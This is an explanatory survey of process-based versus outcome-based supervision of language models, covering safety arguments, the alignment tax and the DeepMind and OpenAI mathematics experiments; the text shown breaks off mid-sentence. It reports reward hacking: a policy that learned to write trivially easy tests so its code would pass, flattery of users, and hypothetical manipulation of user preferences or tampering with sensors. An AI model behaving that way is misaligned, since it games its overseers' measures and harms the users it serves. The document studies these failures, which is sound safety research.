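# Process-based and outcome-based supervision of AI systems: the evidence on their relative cost

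## Rewarding steps, rewarding answers, and what counts as a cost

An AI system can be trained with feedback on the individual steps it takes (process supervision) or only on its final result, such as whether its answer to a problem is correct (outcome supervision). The distinction applies to any system that works in stages, but most of the experiments use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to solve mathematics problems in writing.

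Around 2022 several AI safety researchers recommended process supervision as the safer method, but it has potential drawbacks. Someone or something must judge the steps, and a system that keeps to steps its judges approve of may be less capable than one free to reach the answer by any route that works. Early experiments on mathematics suggested that these drawbacks were small, or even that process supervision worked better. From 2024, however, reasoning models trained by rewarding correct answers took the lead. Whether a developer could supervise steps and stay competitive depends on which costs are included and what counts as supervising a step.

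### How feedback trains a language model

A language model generates text in small pieces, each based on the text before it. On hard problems, it usually does better if it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text need not match the computation inside the network. In the DeepMind paper *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) warn that most of the reasoning may happen in the network's internal activations. A grader who approves every line has therefore approved only the written reasoning, not the computation that produced the answer.

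Much of the training discussed here is reinforcement learning (RL). The model being trained is called the policy, and it chooses the next step based on the problem and the steps so far. It produces many complete attempts, or rollouts. A scoring method gives each attempt a number, the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Training doesn't require example solutions, as long as the policy sometimes produces a good one and the scoring method can identify it.

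In mathematics and programming, a short program can often score an output by comparing an answer with a stored one or by running code against tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes training on such scores, known as RL from verifiable rewards, as optimisation against outcome-based checkers. Without such a checker, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to score the first one's output. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that record only whether the final answer was right, while a process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. Either can supply the reward in RL or pick the best of several finished solutions without changing the policy.

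Process supervision does not require RL. Uesato and colleagues also count training a model to imitate complete human-written solutions as process-based. A long chain of thought does not imply process supervision either, since a model can write pages of working and receive feedback only on the final answer.

The safety worry about RL is reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term for cases where a system earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want if the designer understood it. The cause is a gap between what the designer intends and what the reward measures. For instance, chatbots trained on human ratings can learn to flatter users, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Stronger optimisation makes the gap more dangerous because it is more likely to find behaviour that scores well but helps nobody. Step scores are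 rewards too, so a policy can also hack process supervision by producing steps that look right to the grader but are wrong.

### One problem, graded twice

In an invented problem, a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does she fill? She makes 48 rolls, has 18 left, and fills 3 bags. Suppose a model writes the following solution instead.

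| Line of the solution | Correct result of that calculation | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 46 | 48 | correct | incorrect |
| 46 − 30 = 18 | 16 | correct | incorrect |
| 18 ÷ 6 = 3 | 3 | correct | incorrect |

The first line comes out two too low and the second two too high, so the errors cancel. An outcome grader compares 3 with 3 and awards full marks. When Uesato and colleagues train an ORM, they copy that single verdict onto every line, so the whole outcome column reads "correct". For their PRM, human annotators look for the first major mistake. Every line before it counts as correct, and that line and all later ones count as incorrect. The baker's solution goes wrong in its first line, so every line is labelled incorrect. This includes the last line, even though 18 ÷ 6 is 3, because each label records whether the solution is sound up to that point.

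Suppose another attempt gets 48 and 18 right and then slips, writing 18 ÷ 6 = 4. The outcome grader gives it no credit, just as it would for nonsense. The process grader credits two lines and shows where the solution went wrong. But a person had to read the lines of this attempt to provide that extra information, whereas the stored answer "3" can be used to grade a million attempts at almost no cost.

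Models do sometimes reach right answers through wrong reasoning. Uesato and colleagues give an example, chosen to be unflattering, from a model they trained with RL on final answers. The problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model reached the correct answer, 12, but its reasoning relied on the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". Such an error would be a problem for a pupil trying to learn from the explanation, though not for an engineer who only needs the number. The paper's rule of thumb is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

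### The case for supervising steps

In an April 2022 essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun made the argument for process supervision as a general strategy. They worked at Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They claimed little originality and mostly credited any new ideas to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato.

Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. At the process end, people break a task into pieces they understand and supervise the reasoning in each piece directly. At the outcome end, training adjusts the whole system at once for whatever produces good final results, and its inner parts need not make sense to a human. One of their examples is a system that advises a business. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns, so training favours decisions that look good in hindsight.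 A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who may use other AI tools to examine each one. An intermediate adviser shortlists decisions by foresight, then uses a predictor of long-term results to choose among those that look about equally good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most practical systems to fall in the middle.

Their argument about capabilities concerns tasks with no measurable outcome. Outcome supervision needs outcomes to train on, and a forecast about the next thirty years provides no label until those years have passed. The same problem arises in government policy, institutional planning and much theoretical research, whereas there is plenty of data on what keeps people watching videos or persuades them in a short conversation. If developers knew only how to train on outcomes, they would therefore build AI systems that are good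 at persuasion well before they built ones that give good policy advice. People already trust some work because of its process. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, even though they had no record of near-identical launches.

This argument holds only if people can divide a long task into short pieces they can judge. The essay uses a literature review to illustrate such a division but does not test one. Uesato and colleagues give an example that favours outcome-based supervision. Software can optimise the layout of a computer chip against measured power consumption and area, and nobody has to know why the chosen layout is good. Supervising the same work step by step would take detailed expert knowledge of chip design.

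Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that process-based supervision is safer because training does not push a system to game an outcome measure it is not trained on. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so when they train on outcomes, they reward a proxy that roughly separates good results from bad. A capable enough system may be able to raise its score more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work.

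Uesato and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a hypothetical assistant that talks to the same users many times. If its developer rewards total reported satisfaction, the assistant can get more reward by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not favour the nudge, though it could still happen by accident. They list this among motivations that nobody had yet tested.

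In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that calling the arrangement process-based is "almost a shell game", because each step that a person inspects is itself the outcome of a computation that no person has inspected. The objection is fair, and how much it matters depends on the size of a step. A hidden computation that runs for hours leaves far more room for scheming than one that yields a single line of arithmetic. Stuhlmüller and Byun's plan includes limiting the amount of uninterpretable computation within each component, which answers Byrnes to the extent that a small component can still do useful work.

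Anthropic took up the idea a year after the Ought essay. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contrasts learning by trial and error, where the learner tries strategies until one succeeds, with learning from a coach who corrects the learner's method and may not care much who wins the practice rounds. Anthropic gave three reasons to think coaching is safer. Human experts would continue to understand the steps, because each step would have to be justified to them. Systems would not be rewarded for succeeding by inscrutable or harmful means. And people, or their proxies, could give negative feedback whenever a system started deceiving someone or gathering resources as a means to its goal.

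Anthropic concluded that process-based training might be "the most promising path" to safe and transparent AI, at least for systems about as capable as people or moderately more so. It said the approach addressed many safety concerns "at least on a conceptual level", but it cited no supporting experiments and did not estimate the cost. It still wanted to study the method's limitations and mixtures of process and outcome training.

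### Two ideas under one name

Researchers use the term "process supervision" for two practices. One is checking whether lines of reasoning are correct, as in the baker's problem. The other is approval in foresight, in which an overseer takes a proposed action, such as an email, purchase or business decision, and scores how good it looks before anyone knows its consequences. The two practices are nearly the same in school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues note that their distinction covers any sequence of actions, and that they refer to reasoning steps only because their dataset contains no other kind of action.

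One version of process supervision does not require anyone to check the system's reasoning for correctness. Byrnes, who learned of it from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a system that might think for five hours, with no human able to follow, and then propose sending an email. This meets Karnofsky's definition if the system had no access to the internet or to people during those hours, and if the training signal comes from an overseer who judges the proposal without carrying it out.

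A label can also meet one definition and violate the other. To grade a step in a mathematics solution cheaply, a developer can have a model finish the solution from that point many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This gives a reasonable estimate of whether the step is sound. But Farquhar and colleagues rule out several automatic methods of generating step feedback for their purpose, because approval in foresight must not depend on what happened after the action.

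Their experiments show why the difference matters for safety. They rewarded a policy at each of two steps, first for writing tests and then for writing a program that passed them, and trained it with ordinary RL, which also credits an early step with later rewards. Although each step was scored, the policy still had an incentive to set up the later reward, so it learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that almost any program would pass.

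Evidence about one practice therefore may not apply to the other. A PRM's success in raising accuracy in algebra is little evidence that an overseer could pick out good business decisions in advance. Similarly, if an overseer's limited foresight holds a planner back, that doesn't show that grading algebra line by line would hold a model back. Uesato and colleagues give another reason for caution about results from mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards sound steps as well. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction. If they are right, the choice between process and outcome supervision should matter least in mathematics, where researchers have run most of the experiments.

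### The alignment tax and its parts

The alignment tax is the usual name for what a developer gives up by using a safer method. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Christiano, who attributed the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page measures the tax relative to building an unaligned system, and counts developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from nothing, which leaves no reason to build an unsafe system, to all of the system's performance, which leaves a choice between an unsafe system and none.

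There is no standard way to measure the alignment tax. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) notes that researchers tend to use the term informally or to report the change in benchmark scores after alignment training. Young proposes a geometric definition that treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal representations. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of capabilities, and it runs from 0 to 1. If training can shift the representations by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain possible without reducing capability is B√(1 − τ). This equals B when safety and capability are independent, and zero when safety lies entirely inside the capability space. The definition assumes that models encode such traits as straight-line directions. It also leaves out spending on annotators and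 computers, where process and outcome supervision differ most plainly.

Other writers divide the tax by what the developer loses. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance, cost and date. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, makes a similar division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which lists lost performance, the expense of development, and delay before release. For process supervision, it helps to split the expense into labels and computing power, and to count work the method cannot do at all as a separate part of the tax. Delay mostly follows from these, since collecting labels and running extra training both take time.

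Labels are the most visible expense. One reference answer works for every attempt at a problem, but a human step label applies to only one attempt, and the model being trained keeps producing new attempts as it changes. Annotators must also understand the subject, so labels cost more for harder problems, since far fewer people can check a research proof than the baker's sums. Developers can have models write the labels instead, which replaces some of the wages with computing costs but adds the risk that the labels are wrong.

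Sampling attempts, training reward models and running them on each step all take computing power. Leike suggests measuring weaker performance in computing power too, as the extra computation the safer model needs during use to match the other model. If it must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, although counting only the three additional answers, as in the first example, gives 30%.

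Once labels and computing power are equal, or at least reported, the remaining comparison is final performance. If the safer method performs better, the alignment tax is negative. In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* claimed this result for process supervision, reporting better performance than outcome supervision and a benefit for alignment.

Extra computation cannot always close the gap. Byrnes argues that for highly capable future systems the tax on approval in foresight is "potentially infinite", because an overseer cannot reward a good action without seeing that it is good. In his example, a system designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it used to temper its steel. To tell that this question advances the project, and that a thousand similar ones do not, the overseer might have to redo much of the design. Byrnes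 bases this forecast on his own expectations about how advanced AI will work, and allows that the tax might be zero or negative for the systems of his day. Outcome supervision also has tasks it cannot cover, namely the long-range ones that Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind.

### Why the price affects adoption

Suppose several companies sell access to language models of similar quality, and one adopts a safer training method that makes its model worse at something customers want. Those customers can easily switch to a competitor because the models are rented over the internet. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market unless rules impose it on every company. A company without rivals would feel some of the same pressure, because a weaker product is worth less to its customers and a delayed one brings in no sales until it is released.

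Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator released with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which people adopted more widely. Leike concedes that the products differed in other ways, so the example illustrates the competitive pressure but doesn't measure it. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions, is an example of a negative tax. On average, evaluators preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of OpenAI's customers also chose InstructGPT over untuned models of similar size, without needing to be persuaded to accept a worse product for the sake of safety.

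Stuhlmüller and Byun foresaw the same pressure on process supervision. They granted that a developer could almost always improve a system on any single measure by training it end to end for that measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already displaced more structured ones. Ought hoped that well-built process-based systems might resist this pressure by rejecting changes that made their parts harder to understand. One reader commented on the essay that the people maintaining such a system would have little reason to build in that rule while under strong pressure to improve results.

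How large a tax is tolerable also depends on the use. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research and do not compete for customers. If the computation for that research would normally take 1% of a new model's budget, a tax of 1,000% raises it to only 11%, which a developer might well accept. Christiano's two responses to the tax fit these different situations. Companies and governments can agree to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until it is easy to accept. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected problems with early advanced systems to persuade people to switch to process supervision for the most important and dangerous uses, if it was good enough by then to be a realistic option.

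## DeepMind's 2022 comparison on grade-school problems

In November 2022, seven months after Ought's essay, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language. Most earlier direct comparisons had used algorithmic tasks such as sorting lists of numbers, where a program can generate every correct step. Supervising steps made little difference to how often the DeepMind models reached the right answer, but it made a larger difference to how often the reasoning behind a right answer was sound.

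### The problems and the two measures

The experiments used GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), an OpenAI paper. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. Each comes with a human-written solution. Language models of the time performed poorly on them. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-3 models trained to imitate the written solutions, and estimated that a model trained this way would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the problems, over 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

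Uesato and colleagues trained on 7,118 of the problems, tested on 1,319, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems the model answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains at least one mistake. If a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly and 8 of those 80 solutions contain a reasoning mistake, its final-answer error is 20% and its trace error is 10%.

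Trace error leaves out wrong answers because a simple check already catches them. The safety concern is mistakes that pass the check, and a person has to read the working to find them. For each system they measured, the researchers had annotators read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems.

### The training routes

Every system started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The most process-based method trained this model to imitate the written solutions in GSM8K.

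The most outcome-based method used only five written solutions, which the researchers put in the model's prompt as examples. The model then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept those with the right answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle. This is a simple form of RL that rewards only a correct final answer.

Two other forms of RL replaced the answer check with a reward model. In ORM-based RL, the training program kept the one of the 96 complete solutions that the ORM scored highest. In PRM-based RL, the policy generated 96 versions of the next step, the program kept the one that the PRM scored highest, and the policy continued from there. The researchers could apply RL to the prompted model or to one already trained on the written solutions.

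At test time, each system again generated 96 solutions per problem. If it had no reward model, it chose the most common answer. If it had one, it weighted each solution's vote by the reward model's score, chose the answer with the highest total, and returned the highest-scoring solution that reached that answer. A reward model could therefore help during training, during this final selection, or both.

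### Similar answers, different reasoning

The table shows the main results. The low end of the range beside each trace error counts only mistakes that both annotators marked, and the high end counts mistakes that at least one marked.

| Training | Final selection | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
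| RL on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| ORM-based RL, no imitation | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then ORM-based RL | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM-based RL | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Without a reward model, the model trained with outcome-based supervision got 23.5% of answers wrong and the one trained with process-based supervision got 22.3% wrong, a difference of about 16 problems out of 1,319. Adding a reward model trained on outcomes lowered the error rates to 16.6% and 14.8%, respectively. The process-based result in this second comparison therefore also depended on outcome-based supervision.

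The two methods differed more in their reasoning than in their final answers. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8% contained a reasoning mistake under outcome-based training, compared with 11.4% under imitation. When a reward model selected the solutions, the rate was 12.4% for outcome-based training. For imitation, it was 4.4% with an outcome reward model (ORM) and 3.5% with a process reward model (PRM).

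The face-mask solution with its "2 days in a day" came from the outcome-trained policy. The paper also prints five randomly chosen flawed solutions from that policy. One is for a problem about a class with 30 boys, three times as many girls, and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys. The model wrote that there were 3 boys and repeated itself for several lines, then returned to 30 boys without explanation and reached the correct total of 123.

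The two best systems had final-answer errors of 12.7% and 12.9%, a difference of two or three problems. The previous best result, 16.8%, came from a stronger starting model. The workshop version, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (2022), notes that this result used OpenAI's Codex, which had an error of 23.3% from prompting alone, compared with 41.5% for DeepMind's model. Both of DeepMind's best systems had first imitated written solutions, so the 12.7% result is not purely outcome-based. The best system without that imitation had an error of 13.8%.

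Sounder reasoning may also help a system recognise when it is likely to be wrong. When Uesato and colleagues let the imitation-trained model skip the 30% of problems where its chosen solution had the lowest PRM scores, its final-answer error fell fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. For the model trained on final answers, skipping 30% of problems reduced error only threefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can better estimate its confidence from the steps when the steps are mostly sound, but they did not test this explanation.

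### What the labels cost

RL on final answers needs one to four tokens of human-supplied text per question (a token is a short word or part of one), while imitation needs a written solution of hundreds of tokens. On this dataset, a developer who cared only about answers could come within two percentage points of imitation's accuracy with roughly a hundredth of the labelled text.

The PRM also needed step labels, so annotators read the imitation-trained model's solutions alongside the reference solution and marked the first major mistake. After quality checks, this produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. To get the most from the annotation budget, the researchers used only problems that the model's majority vote got wrong.

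Even for grade-school arithmetic, reliable annotators were hard to find. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a qualifying test. The researchers later discarded the work of four of the 21, about a fifth of the training labels, because it agreed too little with the others' work. They also asked annotators to correct each faulty step, but dropped this request because they could not specify the task precisely enough.

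The extra labels reduced errors only slightly. Using the PRM instead of the ORM to choose among the imitation-trained model's solutions lowered final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1%, a difference of about nine test problems, and trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%.

Outcome labels can cost more than process labels. Uesato and colleagues mention a book-summarising system that Wu and colleagues built in 2021 by having people supervise summaries of short passages, then summaries of those summaries. Having people judge only the summary of a whole book would have been prohibitively expensive. Outcome labels for GSM8K, by contrast, cost very little because the dataset already includes the numerical answers.

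These results fit the paper's rule of thumb, which is to use process feedback only for tasks that lack a reliable and complete measure of success. One such task is answering questions from cited sources, because a reader can't safely rely on even a correct answer without seeing where it came from.

### Why a reward model trained on answers learned to check steps

The most surprising result was that the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels more often (85% of steps) than they matched the labels it was trained on (77%). It was trained only on labels that marked every step as correct or incorrect according to the final answer.

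Part of this follows from how outcome labels work. The baker's solution gets 48 and 18 right but slips on the last division, so the outcome label for its first line is "incorrect". That line contains no sign of the later mistake, and sound first lines usually lead to right answers, so the best guess is "correct", which is also what the annotator would say. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the ORM's predictions also matched the human labels more closely on the last line, where the two kinds of label differ only when flawed working has led to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's.

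This matters for cost because cheap outcome labels can provide much of the benefit of expensive process labels. Selecting solutions with an ORM cut the imitation-trained model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. In RL without imitation, using the ORM's score as the reward instead of the final answer cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, only two percentage points above the system that combined imitation with a PRM.

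However, the effect depends on the task. In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) measured it at Meta with smaller models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their ORMs judged 73–74% of steps correctly on GSM8K, and 77% and 85% on SVAMP, a set of easier problems, most of which need three key steps or fewer. These figures are not directly comparable with DeepMind's 85%, because *GLoRe* used no human judgement and counted a step as correct if the model could reach the right answer from it within eight attempts.

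Havrilla and colleagues also explain why ORMs tend to give scores that are too low. An ORM in effect predicts whether the model that produced its training data will succeed from a given point. If that model usually fails at division, the ORM gives low scores to a division problem before the first mistake, or even before the first step. An ORM is therefore a poorer substitute for step labels on problems that are hard for the model, which are often also the most expensive to label by hand.

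DeepMind's researchers expected the effect to be weaker outside mathematics, where a bad step is more likely to help the measured result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a short derivation that states this condition precisely for RL on final answers. Suppose a share *p* of a policy's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer with probability α, and unsound ones with probability β. If a right answer receives a reward of 1, the average reward is *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. The expected reward for a sound attempt is above that average by (1 − *p*)(α − β), and for an unsound attempt it is below the average by *p*(α − β).

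This form of RL reinforces attempts in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the average, so it favours sound reasoning whenever sound reasoning earns reward more reliably than unsound reasoning does (α > β). In arithmetic, α is usually much larger than β. If manipulating a user raises reported satisfaction more reliably than helping does, β exceeds α, and the same training makes manipulation more common.

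Evidence on reward models outside mathematics is harder to interpret. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared ORMs and PRMs of the same basic design. PRMs were better at judging mathematics solutions, but the two did about equally well on a benchmark covering 14 subjects. This doesn't establish that cheaper labels are good enough outside mathematics, because a language model produced the step labels for the 14 subjects, and Lee and colleagues found that PRMs of this design are particularly sensitive to labelling errors. Their test also measured how well a reward model picked right answers, not whether the reasoning was sound.

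### How firm the findings are

The trace-error figures are noisy. With 200 solutions per system, the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions, and the difference between 19.8% and 11.4% is about 17. Annotators gave the same verdict on 87% of the solutions, but most solutions were sound, so two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The paper prints five randomly chosen mistakes, and its authors thought one was not a mistake, because the annotator had objected to a blank line. The ranges for the outcome and process routes overlap in every comparison. The better evidence is that imitation had the lower trace error both with and without a reward model.

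The researchers also ran RL for five rounds and kept the round with the lowest error on the test problems, which slightly biases comparisons with imitation alone in RL's favor.

The comparison between reward models has a different weakness. DeepMind had too few step labels to train a PRM from scratch, so it fine-tuned the finished ORM into a PRM at a low learning rate. The experiment therefore shows what a small number of step labels adds to an ORM, but gives little evidence of what a PRM could do with plenty of them. OpenAI reached a different conclusion the next year in a larger study on harder problems.

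All these results come from one dataset, GSM8K, which soon stopped being difficult. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported over 80% accuracy on it using small models and a verifier. The dataset also gave the models nothing to tamper with, so the experiments did not test the paper's argument about tampering.

Researchers have since looked for the same kind of error in models trained by RL on harder mathematics, usually with another language model as the judge. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found flawed reasoning behind about 30% of a 7-billion-parameter model's right answers. That share changed little during answer-only RL, although accuracy rose steadily. When they penalised the flawed solutions, accuracy on a competition test improved more slowly at first but ended higher. In a 32-billion-parameter model, Wen and colleagues found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose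 from the first steps of training, as their derivation predicts, though a substantial fraction remained flawed. The two studies used different models and judges, so it remains unclear whether answer-only RL reduces the share of flawed reasoning.

Memorised answers also weaken the assumption that bad steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that jump to the correct result without a valid derivation. When they asked a small model to answer those problems with no working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time, against 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. They think memorisation is a likely contributor. Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 problems chosen because all of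 the small model's right answers to them were unsound, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of 25 from OpenAI's o4-mini. Rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested 40 varied reasoning tasks, extending beyond mathematics. They checked whether a second model gave the same answer when shown only the reasoning as when it could also see the question. By this measure, RL that rewarded only final answers made a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning less complete on 17 of the tasks. First training the model to imitate a small set of good solutions largely fixed the problem. This fits DeepMind's results, in which RL on final answers gave a trace error of 12.1% after imitation training and 19.8% without it.

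## OpenAI's 2023 comparison on competition problems

Six months after DeepMind found little difference in final-answer accuracy between the two kinds of supervision, OpenAI reported a clear advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). OpenAI used a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback than DeepMind had.

The problems came from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 high-school competition problems whose answers a program can check. Lightman and colleagues set aside 500 at random for testing and used the other 12,000 for training. The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. The researchers trained it further on mathematical writing and taught it to put each step on its own line.

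OpenAI then left the generator, the model that writes the solutions, unchanged and used process and outcome labels only to train reward models. It compared the reward models by best-of-N selection, in which the generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them all, and the highest-scoring one is graded on its final answer. A better reward model more often picks a solution with the right answer.

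### How OpenAI collected 800,000 step labels

OpenAI's data labellers read the generator's solutions and rated each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative, so labellers could reject a step for being unreasonable as well as false. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution. Seeing a reference solution might have biased them towards one method.

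At first, labellers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. This process was slow, and many solutions contained long runs of sensible steps that made no progress. This phase supplied only about 5% of the final data. For the rest, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeller stopped at the first negative step. OpenAI admitted labellers to this second phase only if they matched the researchers' ratings at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions.

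Stopping at the first mistake also simplified the comparison with outcome supervision. The two kinds of label then differ only for wrong solutions, where the process label also gives the location of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues argue that either label would take a person about the same effort, because without an answer key a person can only judge a solution by looking for its first mistake. But MATH has an answer key, so the outcome labels in this experiment took no human effort.

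OpenAI publicly released the resulting dataset, PRM800K. It contains about 800,000 step labels, roughly 80 times as many as DeepMind had, on 75,000 solutions to the 12,000 training problems.

The researchers looked for convincing wrong solutions to label rather than sampling at random. These solutions reached a wrong answer but got a high score from the best PRM so far, so the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. Many other wrong solutions contain obvious errors, and paying someone to point these out does little to improve a reward model. The researchers repeated the process over ten rounds, retraining the PRM on the new labels between rounds. As a result, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

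This way of choosing solutions, a form of active learning, depends on the answer key, because without it the researchers could not have known which high-scoring solutions were wrong. PRM800K therefore used both kinds of supervision, and a similar dataset would be harder to collect for tasks without checkable answers.

### From step scores to a choice

A PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, but best-of-N selection needs one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to get the PRM's estimate of the chance that every step is correct.

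Suppose a PRM reads three solutions to the baker's problem, in which the right answer is 3 bags. The probabilities here are invented.

| Solution | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines sound, answer 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Slip in the last line, answer 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two errors that cancel, answer 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

One doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score, even if its answer is right. Multiplying the step probabilities also slightly penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step probability instead avoids this length penalty, but it made little difference on the test problems, where the PRM solved 77.6% with the minimum and 78.2% with the product.

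For the ORM, the score was simply its prediction at the end of the solution.

### The large-scale results

The researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems and compared the two reward models with a majority vote. They also tried Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take for university credit, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions, all released after GPT-4's training data was compiled. For these, they used 100 solutions per question. Lightman and colleagues give these figures in the version published in 2024.

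| Test | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exam questions (234) | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM solved 29 more problems than the ORM. It led at every level of difficulty and for every N, and its lead grew as N increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as it chose from more solutions, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored above the correct ones. The PRM did not get worse when choosing from the same solutions.

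On harder problems, a large pool of attempts helps because valid solutions are rare. One trigonometry problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator reached the right answer, −√3, in 0.1% of its attempts, or about two of the 1,860, and the PRM ranked a valid solution first.

The exam results make it less likely that the PRM's lead came from memorised test problems. People discuss MATH problems on many websites, and the researchers could not be sure they had removed every copy from the training data. The PRM came first on all four kinds of exam. The ORM did worse than the majority vote on all three AP subjects, so its small overall lead over voting came entirely from the competition questions.

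### A fairer comparison with smaller models

The large-scale comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The PRM's training set, PRM800K, consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. It would have given the ORM very few right answers to learn from, so the researchers trained the ORM on 100 random solutions per problem instead. That set was about ten times larger and did not overlap with PRM800K. Training the ORM on a mixture of PRM800K and random solutions gave no improvement.

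Grading by final answer also complicated the comparison, because it counts solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. These false positives may be a flaw of outcome supervision in general or just unusually common in the MATH dataset.

Separating these effects with human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used the large PRM as a substitute labeller. They built smaller models with about 200 times less pretraining computation than GPT-4, and had a small generator write between 1 and 200 solutions per training problem. They then trained three kinds of reward model on identical solutions:

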